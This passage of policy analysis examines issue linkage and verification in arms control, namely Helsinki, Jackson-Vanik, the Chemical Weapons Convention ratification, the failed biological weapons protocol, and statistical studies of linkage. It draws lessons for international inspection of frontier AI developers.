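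In *Uncivil Society* (2009), the historian Stephen Kotkin made the broader criticism that organised opposition was tiny in most of Eastern Europe outside Poland, and that the ruling establishments brought about their own collapse through debt and economic failure. Gorbachev's refusal to send troops in 1989 also mattered more directly than the review meetings.

Thomas's evidence is strongest on how dissidents organised and gained foreign support, since they named their groups after the agreement and quoted it in their reports. It is weaker on why Communist rule ended, because many other pressures increased at the same time. Even the narrower effect is important for a non-binding text with no inspectors. At Helsinki, governments agreed in advance to meet again and answer questions, and people inside the countries concerned took risks to supply the evidence.

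### Differences in who set the terms

The Soviet Union negotiated every sentence of the Final Act and could have blocked any of them, but it could only accept or refuse the Trade Act, which Congress had passed after a bargain among American politicians. Kissinger could not improve the offer without reopening that bargain. Moscow also knew that the administration that would have to carry out the linkage had opposed it from the beginning.

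Brezhnev also had more to show at home from Helsinki than from the trade law. Helsinki gave him accepted borders and a summit of 35 leaders. The trade law offered small loans and lower tariffs, and the tariffs mattered little to a country that mainly exported raw materials. In exchange, he would have had to let American politicians judge his emigration policy every year. Ford gained less than Brezhnev from Helsinki in the short term, but he was acting with allies who valued the third basket and could point to reunited families.

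The human rights clauses of the Final Act were as public as Jackson's statements, so publicity alone does not explain the different results. Every signatory of the Final Act accepted the same duties, alongside a promise of non-intervention, so no government had to present them as a surrender. The Soviet leaders may also have expected to get away with more. Gromyko reportedly reassured worried colleagues that they would remain masters in their own house. Jackson's terms, by contrast, applied only to Communist countries, and he announced a number that anyone could use to check whether Moscow had complied.

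That precision made the American condition harder to accept but easier to check, while the Helsinki promises were so loose that governments argued about them for 15 years. Putting the condition into law also made it hard to remove once a country had met it. Congress did not repeal Jackson's amendment for Russia until December 2012, two decades after the Soviet Union had dissolved and its former citizens could leave freely. The law that repealed it also imposed new sanctions over human rights.

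## The chemical and biological weapons treaties

To verify a ban on chemical or biological weapons, inspectors have to enter private companies, because plants that make medicines or pesticides can also make weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, allows these inspections and bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The United States joined before it took effect, and the American chemical industry was among its strongest supporters. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no verification system. Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add one, but the talks collapsed in July 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, part of which American drug and biotechnology companies had opposed.

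### How chemical companies helped to write the rules

*U.S. Senate Ratification of the CWC* (Parachini, 1997) notes that the chemical industry once opposed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. In the 1980s the world's main producers were still divided over inspections, partly because they feared losing industrial secrets. They jointly backed a ban on chemical weapons in 1989, at a conference in Australia with 70 governments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*. An Australian delegate called their joint statement the first the global industry had ever made on any subject.

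In the United States, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) worked with negotiators under several presidents. Its members owned more than 90 per cent of the country's capacity to make basic chemicals, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. The industry helped write the rules on inspections and confidential information, and the CMA tested them in seven full trial inspections at chemical plants, according to the Federation's *Industry, business support CWC*. Company representatives also helped design the short form that most companies would have to fill in.

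The resulting rules are strictest for the chemicals closest to weapons. Senator Joe Biden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, explained them at a hearing recorded in the committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997).

| Chemicals | Who has duties | Biden's estimate for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and direct ingredients with little or no commercial use | Producers and users | 11 facilities |
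| Schedule 2: direct ingredients with limited commercial use | Producers and users, mostly above 1 ton | Fewer than 35 facilities |
| Schedule 3: indirect ingredients with wide commercial use | Companies that produce, import or export more than 30 tons | About 100 facilities |
| Other organic chemicals | Producers of more than 200 tons, or 30 tons for some types | Up to 1,800 companies, mainly for reporting |

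Oil refineries, explosives makers and plastics producers are exempt, as are plants that make ordinary organic chemicals by biological processes. Frederick Webber, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, said that only about 200 American facilities would have to both file reports and undergo inspections, and that most of them belonged to the association's members.

The companies also won protection for trade secrets. Routine inspections follow an agreement that the government negotiates with the plant's participation. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department explained that if a manufacturer feared inspectors would copy his production methods, officials would ask him which areas and procedures he wanted to keep hidden and write those limits into the agreement. The inspectors would need only enough evidence to establish that he was not making a banned chemical.

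A member that suspects cheating can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. Under "managed access" rules, the host government negotiates with the inspectors over which places, records and data they may see. If it denies access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way.

### Why the industry supported ratification

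Webber told the senators that his industry had a special responsibility because weapons makers could misuse products intended for medicine, crop protection and fire prevention. The industry also had commercial reasons to support the treaty. The United States had committed itself in 1985 to destroying its existing stockpile and had later decided to make no new chemical weapons. American export controls were already strict, so the treaty would mainly require other countries to do the same. The Reagan and Bush administrations had also insisted that the treaty restrict trade with countries that did not join. The industry exported $60 billion of goods a year, and Webber warned in a letter quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC* that it could lose "hundreds of millions in overseas sales" if the United States stayed out.

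In Putnam's terms, those penalties enlarged the American win-set by making the lack of an agreement worse for the United States. They also gave a powerful domestic group a reason to campaign for inspections of its own plants.

Senator Helms, the committee's chairman, replied that the CMA spoke for only 191 companies, while the treaty would affect 3,000 to 8,000 businesses. He quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, who argued that big companies cope easily with regulation and that this keeps smaller competitors out of the market. But an official of the National Federation of Independent Business, the largest small-business association, called it "100% incorrect" that his group opposed the treaty. He expected the treaty to have no effect on its members.

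The better objection was that inspections could enable espionage. Kathleen Bailey of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory described a mock inspection at a plant that made rocket propellant. Analysts tested samples with a gas chromatograph/mass spectrometer, which separates a mixture and identifies its components. They learned which chemicals the propellant contained and much about how the plant made it, all of which was classified. Supporters of the treaty answered that inspectors would search only for listed chemicals. Bailey did not think anyone could enforce that limit, because researchers at her laboratory had recovered classified information from an instrument even after cleaning it.

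### The Senate vote and the price Helms obtained

President Clinton submitted the treaty in November 1993 but did little to promote it while his party controlled the Senate. Republicans won control a year later, and an attempt at ratification failed in September 1996, shortly before the presidential election. The following month a 65th country ratified, which meant the treaty would take effect on 29 April 1997. The United States would face the trade restrictions if it had not joined by then.

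Helms kept the treaty in his committee. He had wanted for some time to merge three foreign affairs agencies into the State Department, and he said he would block ratification unless the administration found a way to reorganise them, according to Government Executive's *State to Swallow USIA, ACDA* (1997). On 18 April the administration announced that the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the US Information Agency would join the department, while the Agency for International Development would keep its autonomy but report to the Secretary of State. The Senate voted on the treaty six days later.

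Helms had publicly stated a condition, the administration largely met it, and he released the treaty within days. This sequence makes it hard to believe Clinton's answer when a reporter asked about an exchange with Helms: "There was no linkage" (the White House's *Remarks by the President in Press Availability* (1997)). Parachini, who coordinated groups campaigning for ratification, wrote that Helms had extracted the commitment, and the Arms Control Association described his methods as "hostage-taking tactics". The linkage was tactical, since how the government organised its overseas broadcasting and information work had no bearing on chemical weapons.

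Both sides gave up less in the exchange than it seemed. The State Department had wanted to absorb the arms control agency since 1993, but a Democratic Congress had stopped it, so some officials welcomed Helms's demand. Helms allowed a vote on the treaty but still voted against it. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Policy Agency Reorganization in the 105th Congress* records that Congress later enacted the reorganisation, which gave the Secretary of State more authority over foreign aid.

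The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed, with Republicans split 29 to 26 in favor. Leklem's *Senate Gives Advice and Consent; U.S. Becomes Original CWC Party* reported that Clinton completed ratification the next day, four days before the treaty took effect. The deadline had helped both sides in the bargaining, because it made delay harder for Republicans to defend and made the administration more willing to make concessions to get a vote. The test ban treaty, which the Senate rejected in 1999, had no such deadline.

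### The conditions that weakened inspection

Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, bargained separately over the terms of approval. Negotiators drew up 33 conditions and agreed on 28 of them, according to a senator's speech in the Congressional Record. The Senate adopted those 28 and dropped the other five. Many of them only require reports or restate the powers of Congress, but several affect inspections, as the text of the resolution (U.S. Senate (1997)) makes clear:

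- Samples: inspectors may not send any sample they collect in the United States to a laboratory abroad.
- Warrants: if an owner refuses entry, officials need an administrative warrant for a routine inspection and a criminal warrant, based on probable cause, for a challenge inspection.
- Money: the regular American contribution to the inspecting organisation may not exceed $25 million a year, adjusted for inflation, without further approval from Congress.
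- Research: the government may not start new work to improve the organisation's verification methods without an agreement to share the costs.
- Secrets: if an inspector leaks business information and harms an American company, the United States must withhold half its contribution unless the organisation lifts the inspector's immunity or the company is satisfied.

Michael Krepon was president of the Stimson Center, a research institute that had campaigned for the treaty. He thought the ban on exporting samples did the most damage. In his chapter of *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Krepon, Smithson and Parachini, 1997), he predicted that China, Russia and Iran would probably copy the ban. Inspectors who suspected one of those governments of breaking the treaty would then have to rely on tests done inside that country. Krepon added that the treaty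 already had ample ways to protect sensitive samples.

He also found that the sample ban came more from a concession the president's National Security Council staff offered in advance than from Republican insistence. The ban is therefore weak evidence of what the Senate would have refused. Negotiators who expect a veto can give away more than those who hold it would have demanded.

The warrant condition matters most for challenge inspections. Another country's suspicions might rest on secret intelligence that it would not show to an American judge, and officials might be unable to establish probable cause without that intelligence. A law that Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the treaty went further and let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. The practical effect of these limits remains uncertain because no member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's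 first 25 years. Routine inspections have gone ahead, and members have destroyed all the chemical weapons stockpiles they declared.

### The proposed protocol on biological weapons

When governments negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, many thought such weapons had little military use. They became more worried as suspicions grew that some members were cheating, and in 1995 a group of member states began to negotiate a binding protocol. The group's instructions, quoted by Malcolm Dando of the University of Bradford, required it to protect commercial secrets and "legitimate national security needs", and to avoid harming research and industrial development.

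The drafts combined three measures. Governments would declare certain laboratories and factories every year. Inspectors could investigate a suspected violation if a council of member states approved. Inspectors would also visit declared sites whose owners had not been accused of anything, either to encourage accurate declarations or to clear up questions about one. The combination resembled earlier arms control agreements, and Dando and Whitby (2025) recount how a former CIA deputy director for intelligence explained the reasons for using it again.

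PhRMA, the main American drug industry association, accepted annual declarations and challenge investigations but opposed the other visits. Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues' *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, published in August 2000, sets out its position. The article was an unusual collaboration between PhRMA and scientists from the Federation of American Scientists who wanted a strong protocol. The scientists considered visits essential, but the companies thought the visits' value did not justify the risk to their secrets and reputations. A single strain of bacteria can represent a large part of a company's investment, and an inspector could remove a sample far more easily than chemical production equipment. News that weapons inspectors had visited a vaccine plant could also alarm the public, even if the inspectors found nothing wrong.

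The two groups did agree on how to protect companies. They wanted American law to let each site's manager, not the government, decide what visitors could see, and to let companies review declarations about their own plants and comment on proposed inspectors. They expected these guarantees to make the industry more favourable to the protocol, so its opposition was not absolute.

PhRMA and the Biotechnology Industry Organization had supported the chemical treaty, which their members had less reason to fear because it concentrates on makers of particular chemicals and exempts many biological processes. Under the biological protocol, their members' laboratories would have been the obvious places to inspect. The two groups' support for verification therefore depended on what inspectors would examine.

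### American biodefence and the rejection of July 2001

By spring 2001 the group had a 343-page working draft full of disputed passages. The group's Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, replaced it with a 218-page compromise text. The Acronym Institute reported that some fifty countries spoke in favour of finishing the negotiations when the group met in July. Some delegates suspected others of rushing to praise the text because they expected the United States to reject it and take the blame.

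On 25 July, Ambassador Donald Mahley announced that the United States could not support the protocol text "even with changes" (State Department, International Information Programs, *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"*, 2001). His domestic reasons included inadequate safeguards for trade secrets, since even a plant's capacity or layout could help a competitor. He also said the text lacked provisions that American negotiators had long described as necessary for Senate approval.

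The third domestic reason was secrecy about defence. The United States had the largest biodefence programme that any participant had described, and Mahley said it therefore had more national security interests at risk than anyone else. Six weeks later, American newspapers revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy. Officials described both projects as defensive and legal, but foreign inspectors might have disagreed.

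Other states had also linked the protocol to trade. Some wanted members to dissolve the groups that coordinate export controls, mainly the Australia Group, which restricts sales of materials useful for chemical and biological weapons. Mahley objected to governments that called trade and development commitments "prices" for accepting security measures, and said the convention was "a disarmament treaty, not a trade treaty".

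The United States had little room to concede this point because in 1997 the Senate had declared that the collapse of the Australia Group would be a fundamental change in the circumstances of American membership of the chemical treaty. Some defenders of the rejection have since argued that these demands would have deadlocked the talks anyway. Nobody can test that claim, because the American announcement ended serious bargaining over the text.

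### Whether the protocol would have caught anyone

Mahley's main argument was technical. A plant that makes the ingredients of chemical weapons needs distinctive equipment because the materials are toxic and corrosive. Economics also limits production to a modest number of sites. Inspectors can list those sites and visit them regularly, and an unlisted plant is suspicious in itself. But almost any sizeable laboratory could make biological weapons under some conditions. Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and argued that the list would change constantly.

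Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant laboratories, declares 100 of them and receives five random visits a year to the declared ones. If one of the 10,000, chosen at random, is making weapons, inspectors have a 5 in 10,000 chance of visiting it in any year. A government can reduce that chance to zero by making the weapons in an undeclared laboratory. Most visits would also be to rich countries with large biotechnology industries, where Mahley saw the least danger.

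Inspectors who visited the right building might still miss a violation. According to Lisa Seachrist, industry representatives argued that operators with advance notice could flush their equipment with bleach. The Cato Institute's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* said that medical research and weapons research can look alike and differ mainly in intent. American officials had concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce complete or accurate information.

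Defenders of the protocol answered that they did not expect random visits to find a weapons laboratory, but that the visits could still hinder a weapons programme. According to the Arms Control Association, the former CIA official Douglas MacEachin argued that a government would ideally hide its programme in a commercial plant, where it could buy equipment without attracting attention. If it had to declare that plant and might receive visitors, it would move the work to a secret site, which would be riskier to run and supply.

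*The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) called the American decision "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments". A witness named Leonard had already told a House hearing that completing the imperfect protocol would improve American security. Mahley also testified at that hearing (*The Biological Weapons Convention*, 2001).

MacEachin's argument counters the complaint that visits would miss most laboratories, but it depends on how much harder it is to work in secret than behind a commercial front. The Pentagon's small factory in Nevada suggests that secret production need not be difficult, at least on a small scale. A programme large enough to arm missiles would be harder to hide. The protocol would probably have been more useful against large state programmes than small ones, but it would not have offered the confidence that chemical inspectors can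 in either case.

### Why the two efforts ended differently

| | Chemical treaty | Biological protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | Helped write the rules and campaigned for them | Accepted declarations and challenge investigations, opposed other visits |
| Government secrecy | The United States had already decided to destroy its stockpile and make no new weapons | Large and partly secret biodefence programme |
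| Feasibility | Limited number of recognisable plants | Thousands of ordinary laboratories |
| Senate | Approved with 28 conditions | No vote, but officials expected difficulty |

The evidence does not show that industry decided the result for the biological protocol, because the United States rejected more than the drug companies did. PhRMA could accept declarations and challenge investigations, so a government acting only on its behalf could have offered to sign if the visits were removed. Mahley instead said no set of changes would be enough.

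The change of government in January 2001 probably explains part of the difference. Clinton had called for a biological inspection system, while George W. Bush's administration was sceptical of arms control agreements in general. But Mahley had represented the United States under both presidents, and he said his objections dated from the first sessions in 1995. Bush may therefore have turned long-standing objections into a refusal. The Senate never voted on ratification, so the negotiator's claim about it remains untested.

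Technical feasibility also affected the other factors. Few chemical plants mattered, so negotiators could exempt most companies. This made the industry easier to win over and gave senators less reason to worry about small businesses. In biology, wider coverage would have improved detection a little but exposed more companies and defence laboratories.

### What carries over to AI developers

In public, the heads of leading AI companies sound more like the chemical industry than the drug industry. At the Security Council in September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common international standards for measuring what frontier models can do and how dangerous they are, Xinhua reported. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed common tests for misuse and loss of control, and wanted states to be able to verify one another's commitments. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested mandatory sharing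 of complete records of what AI agents do. Ten developers have also supported President Macron's call for independent evaluations.

These statements are encouraging but too general to show what the companies would accept. The drug companies also supported verification in principle, and the disagreement appeared only when negotiators proposed visits that did not require an accusation. The AI proposals reported from the Security Council did not settle whether foreign inspectors could enter a company's offices, examine a model's weights or test a system before its release. The chemical companies answered such questions by testing draft inspection procedures in their own plants. AI developers could do the same with inspectors from several countries, which would make their objections specific enough to negotiate over.

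For now, only a few companies train frontier models, and they need large data centres, so an inspectorate could list the important sites much as it lists chemical plants. A treaty could exempt developers who use less than a set amount of computing power, as the chemical treaty exempts small producers. But if people copy the weights of existing dangerous models, or better methods let them build new ones with ordinary equipment, inspectors will face the problem that Mahley described in biology. Inspections would still cover the largest developers but could miss the most dangerous users.

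Managed access would work well for some AI tests. An evaluator can question a model on the company's own computers without seeing its weights, and report only whether the model passed an agreed threshold. More thorough tests would raise Bailey's objection, because they might reveal how the company trained the model. A government might also forbid inspectors to take weights or test records abroad. That would protect valuable property, but other countries could copy the rule, and inspectors would again depend on the cooperation of the government they were checking.

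AI companies also lack the commercial incentive that the chemical companies had. No AI treaty threatens to restrict exports from countries that stay outside it, so American developers lose no sales if the United States refuses to sign. They might still welcome rules that impose the same costs on foreign competitors. Smaller companies could then repeat Rumsfeld's complaint that the largest firms had helped write rules that only they could afford to follow.

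The greater obstacle is the American government. The chemical industry helped three successive presidents complete a treaty they wanted, and the United States had already decided to give up the weapons. By contrast, the Trump administration opposes international control of AI and wants to keep its military lead. Secret military models would raise the same difficulty as secret biodefence work. Negotiators could exclude them, as they excluded defence from the Council of Europe treaty. That treaty also lets governments choose not to apply its main obligations to private companies. An inspection agreement that excluded both military models and private companies would cover very little.

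## What statistical studies find about linkage and agreement

Senator Jesse Helms stopped blocking the chemical weapons treaty after he won a reorganisation of the State Department, while Senator Henry Jackson's condition on emigration helped to sink a trade agreement with Moscow. These cases show that linkage can succeed or fail, but not how often. Researchers have tried to find out by statistically comparing many negotiations with and without linkage. The main studies concern trade, debt and military alliances, not AI. Musgrave's 2010 review of this research found mixed results on whether linkage succeeds and even on whether governments use it often.

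### Farm trade with Japan and Europe

Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, studied American negotiations with Japan and the EU over farm trade between 1970 and 1999. Farmers in both places had political influence far out of proportion to their numbers, so governments found it very hard to open these markets. Davis concluded that Japan and the EU were more likely to open them when a formal package tied farm goods to industrial ones.

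An earlier version, Davis (2001), in *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*, gives detailed figures for 153 cases with Japan and 114 with the EU. Each case is one product or group of products in one negotiation, and the outcome is no liberalisation, minor liberalisation or major liberalisation. Davis scored the strength of linkage from 0 to 3:

- 0: talks on farm goods alone;
- 1: talks on several sectors with no obligation to settle them together, such as those among Asia-Pacific economies (APEC) in 1998;
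- 2: the Tokyo Round of world trade talks (1973–79), which had a joint agenda but let countries choose among ten separate agreements;
- 3: the Uruguay Round (1986–94), in which countries had to accept or reject everything together, and legal complaints that covered both farm and industrial goods.

She then kept other factors, such as economic growth, at their average values and calculated how much each change would alter the probability of major liberalisation. The table gives the results in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

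| Change | Japan | EU |
|---|---|---|
| From farm goods alone to the strongest package | +70 (45 to 86) | +41 (16 to 62) |
| A ruling that the policy broke world trade rules | +66 (49 to 78) | No clear effect |
| A settlement during formal consultations, before any ruling | No clear effect | +24 (0 to 47) |
| From no American threat to the strongest | +38 (9 to 62) | No clear effect |
| Other countries joining the American demand | −42 (−61 to −20) | No clear effect |
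| France chairing the EU Council at the start and end of talks | Not applicable | −35 (−50 to −14) |

Of these factors, only the package had a large and clear effect in both places. Davis argues this is because a package gives exporters a reason to lobby against farmers. In December 1991 the head of the world trade body, Arthur Dunkel, combined all the Uruguay Round drafts into a single text. Japan's export association immediately endorsed the whole text and urged the government to be more flexible on farming. Two years later Japan ended its ban on rice imports. In the looser APEC talks of 1998, Japanese business stayed largely silent, and the government refused even a small concession on fish.

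The effect of threats depended much more on domestic politics. A specific American threat had an estimated 15 per cent chance of leading to major liberalisation when Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party held 40 per cent of the seats in the lower house, and a 74 per cent chance when it held 60 per cent. Only a secure government could risk angering some rural voters. The effect of a package did not vary in this way, probably because it won the government new supporters as well as angering farmers.

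The confidence intervals probably make these results look more certain than they are. A 1988 legal case against Japan counts as 12 observations because it covered 12 groups of products. The Uruguay Round supplies about 21 of the Japanese observations and 26 of the European ones. Products in the same round share a deadline and political conditions, so they are not independent tests. The study largely compares one strongly linked round with everything else, so any other reason governments had to liberalise in those years could look like an effect of linkage.

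Both world trade rounds in the sample also ended in agreement. Governments launched the next round, Doha, in 2001 on the same all-or-nothing principle and never completed it. Talks broke down in July 2008 largely because the United States and India disagreed over how far India could raise tariffs to protect its farmers. If Davis's data had extended to Doha, the estimated benefit of a package would probably have been smaller.

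### Trade offers in alliance negotiations

Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, asked whether states were more likely to form a military alliance when one of them offered cooperation on trade. States usually negotiate alliances and trade separately, so a government that combines the two is probably trying to win agreement. A list of treaties can't show whether such offers helped, because it leaves out the offers that failed, so Poast took successful negotiations from a database of alliance treaties and searched diplomatic histories for failed ones.

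One dataset covers 308 alliance negotiations from 1815 to 1945, each involving at least one European state. Of these, 181 produced an alliance and 127 did not. Only 20 included an economic offer, 12 on trade and eight on aid. In one failed negotiation in 1877, the British prime minister wanted an alliance with Austria–Hungary against Russia and asked, "How much money do you want?"

Poast compared each negotiation that included a trade offer with a similar one that did not. He matched them on factors including the size of the armed forces, the number of states, whether those states shared borders, and whether war was near. Between 1860 and 1945, a trade offer raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points. He also reported this result in his dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*.

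That figure is based on at most a dozen trade offers, and historians may have overlooked others that failed. Suppose, for example, that 10 of 100 negotiations included a trade offer and nine of those succeeded, while 49 of the other 90 succeeded. The success rates are 90 and 54 per cent, a difference of 36 points. If five of the failed negotiations without a recorded offer had included one that historians missed, the rates would be 60 per cent (9 of 15) and 58 per cent (49 of 85), a difference of only 2 points.

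Poast tried to allow for the missing offers by calculating an upper limit on the true effect. Under fairly weak assumptions about those offers, the limit was 23 points. *Causal Inference without Ignorability* (Mebane and Poast 2013) presents a way to check how much such limits depend on their assumptions.

He later applied the same matching method to the years from 1815 to 1859 and found the opposite: a trade offer reduced the probability of an alliance by 51 percentage points. He advised great caution because the sample was so small, but he had a plausible explanation, which is that an offer is unlikely to help if the other government does not want what it contains. Before Britain and France signed a major free trade treaty in 1860, many European governments saw little value in freer trade and suspected that it mainly served Britain. When Spain asked for help against rebellions in its colonies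 in 1816, Britain demanded that Spain open them to trade, and Spain refused.

Economic offers were also rare, appearing in fewer than 7 per cent of the negotiations. Poast inferred that they are difficult to make, partly because they can be unpopular at home and partly because officials must then ensure that their own country complies. If so, the negotiators in his sample may often have avoided linkage where domestic opponents would have defeated it.

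### Debt, human rights and votes at the United Nations

Musgrave reports that the political scientist Michael Tomz found little support for the idea that governments repay foreign debts because they fear linkage. A creditor country could restrict trade with a borrower that stops paying, so Tomz compared borrowers' decisions to repay with how much they depended on trade with their lenders. He explained repayment mainly by reputation, because a government that defaults will find it harder to borrow again.

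The weak result suggests that creditor countries often don't use their potential leverage, probably because trade sanctions that help their bondholders would hurt their exporters. It doesn't show that explicit threats would fail, since this evidence concerns implied linkage, in which a borrower depends on a creditor's market but may never hear a threat to close it.

Explicit conditions have a better record in research on human rights. Emilie Hafner-Burton found in 2005 that governments respected human rights more when trade agreements made preferential access depend on it. Her finding resembles what defenders of Jackson's amendment claim about emigration, but she measured how governments treated their own people, not whether states reached an agreement. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland presented evidence in 2009 that the United States used its influence in international organisations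 to buy support from temporary members of the UN Security Council. Such side payments do not appear in the text of a resolution, so public documents may not show whether governments used them.

### Linked promises can be stronger or more fragile

Signing an agreement achieves little if governments later break it. *Linkage Politics* models compliance as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating once but loses the benefits of future cooperation. A government keeps a promise if that loss is larger than the gain from cheating. When it links two promises, breaking either one ends cooperation on both. The promises can be made to different partners, since voters or a legislature can punish a broken promise to a foreign state, and foreign states can punish a broken promise made at home.

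The numbers below are hypothetical.

| Promise | Gain from cheating | Loss of future cooperation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| International promise alone | 10 | 7 | The government breaks it |
| Domestic promise alone | 4 | 12 | The government keeps it |
| Both, linked | 14 | 19 | The government keeps both |
| Both, linked, when the domestic loss is only 6 | 14 | 13 | The government breaks both |

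In the third row, the domestic promise is credible enough to make up for the weakness of the international one. In the last row it isn't, so linkage leads the government to break both promises, even though it would have kept the domestic one on its own, since 6 is more than 4. Linkage can also make both promises fail by accident. If a new legislature cancels the domestic part, the foreign partner may stop cooperating even though the government wanted to continue.

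Research on treaties gives some support to the hopeful view of linkage. Brett Ashley Leeds and Burcu Savun found in 2007 that states were less likely to violate alliances that included linked issues. Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, examined buffer states, which lie between two recent or current enemies and have trouble finding reliable allies because they are likely to be invaded. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded less often and exploited less often by their allies. But allies that already intended to defend a buffer state may have been more willing to sign a trade agreement with it, so the trade provisions may have reflected commitment rather than caused it.

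The political scientist Daniel Drezner is more worried about tactical linkage, the fragile version. He wrote *The Downside of Tactical Issue Linkage* (2026) after President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, when Trump called a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip". Trump did not say what he wanted for it, but he had been pressing China to buy American aircraft and farm goods. Drezner accepts that tactical linkage can make sense for a country with leverage on many subjects, but he argues that most American administrations since the Second World War were right to negotiate subjects separately where each had its own working institutions and norms.

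Drezner's article argues from history and contains no statistical test. Lohmann's model supports his concern, because a quarrel over soybeans could affect Taiwan's defence once the two are linked. China used the same arms package as leverage that summer, when it held up a Pentagon official's visit. Davis's findings do not support a general rule against linkage, but they fit a narrower version of Drezner's argument, since American threats worked less reliably than packages that every participant had agreed to negotiate as a whole.

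### How the estimates could be wrong

Negotiators do not link issues at random, which may bias estimates of linkage's effect. George Downs and his co-authors argued in 1996 that states add subjects to a treaty mainly when they are already likely to agree on the first one. If so, linked negotiations would succeed more often even if linkage did nothing, and the estimates are too high. Governments may also save linkage for deals that would otherwise fail, in which case the estimates are too low. Lee, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, notes that the United States has long used linkage to build support at home for trade deals. Matching reduces both errors only for factors researchers can measure, such as army size, and not for trust or private enthusiasm.

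Gaps in the record usually make linkage look more successful than it is, because treaties record the offers that worked, while failed offers may be mentioned only in private conversations or secret cables. American diplomats told Slovenia to take a prisoner from Guantánamo Bay if it wanted a meeting with President Obama. The exchange never happened, and the public learned of the offer from leaked cables. Secrecy can also hide successful linkage. The treaty returning Okinawa to Japan was linked to textiles but did not mention them, so a researcher who had only its text would count it as an agreement reached without linkage.

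Even a correct estimate of linkage's effect in trade may be a poor guide to security. Poast, by contrast, argues that if linkage works for alliances, where a state's survival may be at stake, it should work for easier subjects too. But his results for the period before 1860 suggest that success depends less on the stakes than on whether the other side values the offer. American chips may therefore be a weak offer to China, which appears to prefer domestic ones.

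In farm talks, governments could also easily check whether a tariff had fallen, and exporters knew what they would earn. AI talks may lack these advantages. Chip companies might lobby for a package that opened the Chinese market, but they would do so for the sales, not the safety terms. Both main studies also cover issues that governments can easily separate, so neither measures the effect of linking issues that depend on each other in practice, such as safety testing and access to the models tested.

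### Public support for linked AI agreements

A survey experiment could avoid some of these problems. Researchers might ask one random group of Americans whether they would support an agreement with China on safety tests, and ask another group about the same agreement with chip sales included. Because the groups are random, a difference in support would come from the linkage and not from the kind of negotiation in which governments use it. No published survey experiment is known to have tested linkage in an international AI agreement. The 2025 Gallup survey on AI safety rules was an ordinary poll that did not ask respondents to consider a treaty or concession.

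Such an experiment would measure only one part of a win-set. Respondents would not lose a job or a contract if the agreement took effect, and most would know little about chips. It could still show whether a concession to China loses more public support than a safety commitment gains, and whether this differs between the two parties' voters. Negotiators would also need to know how senators, ministries and companies would react, and those groups have reasons to exaggerate their objections when a researcher asks.
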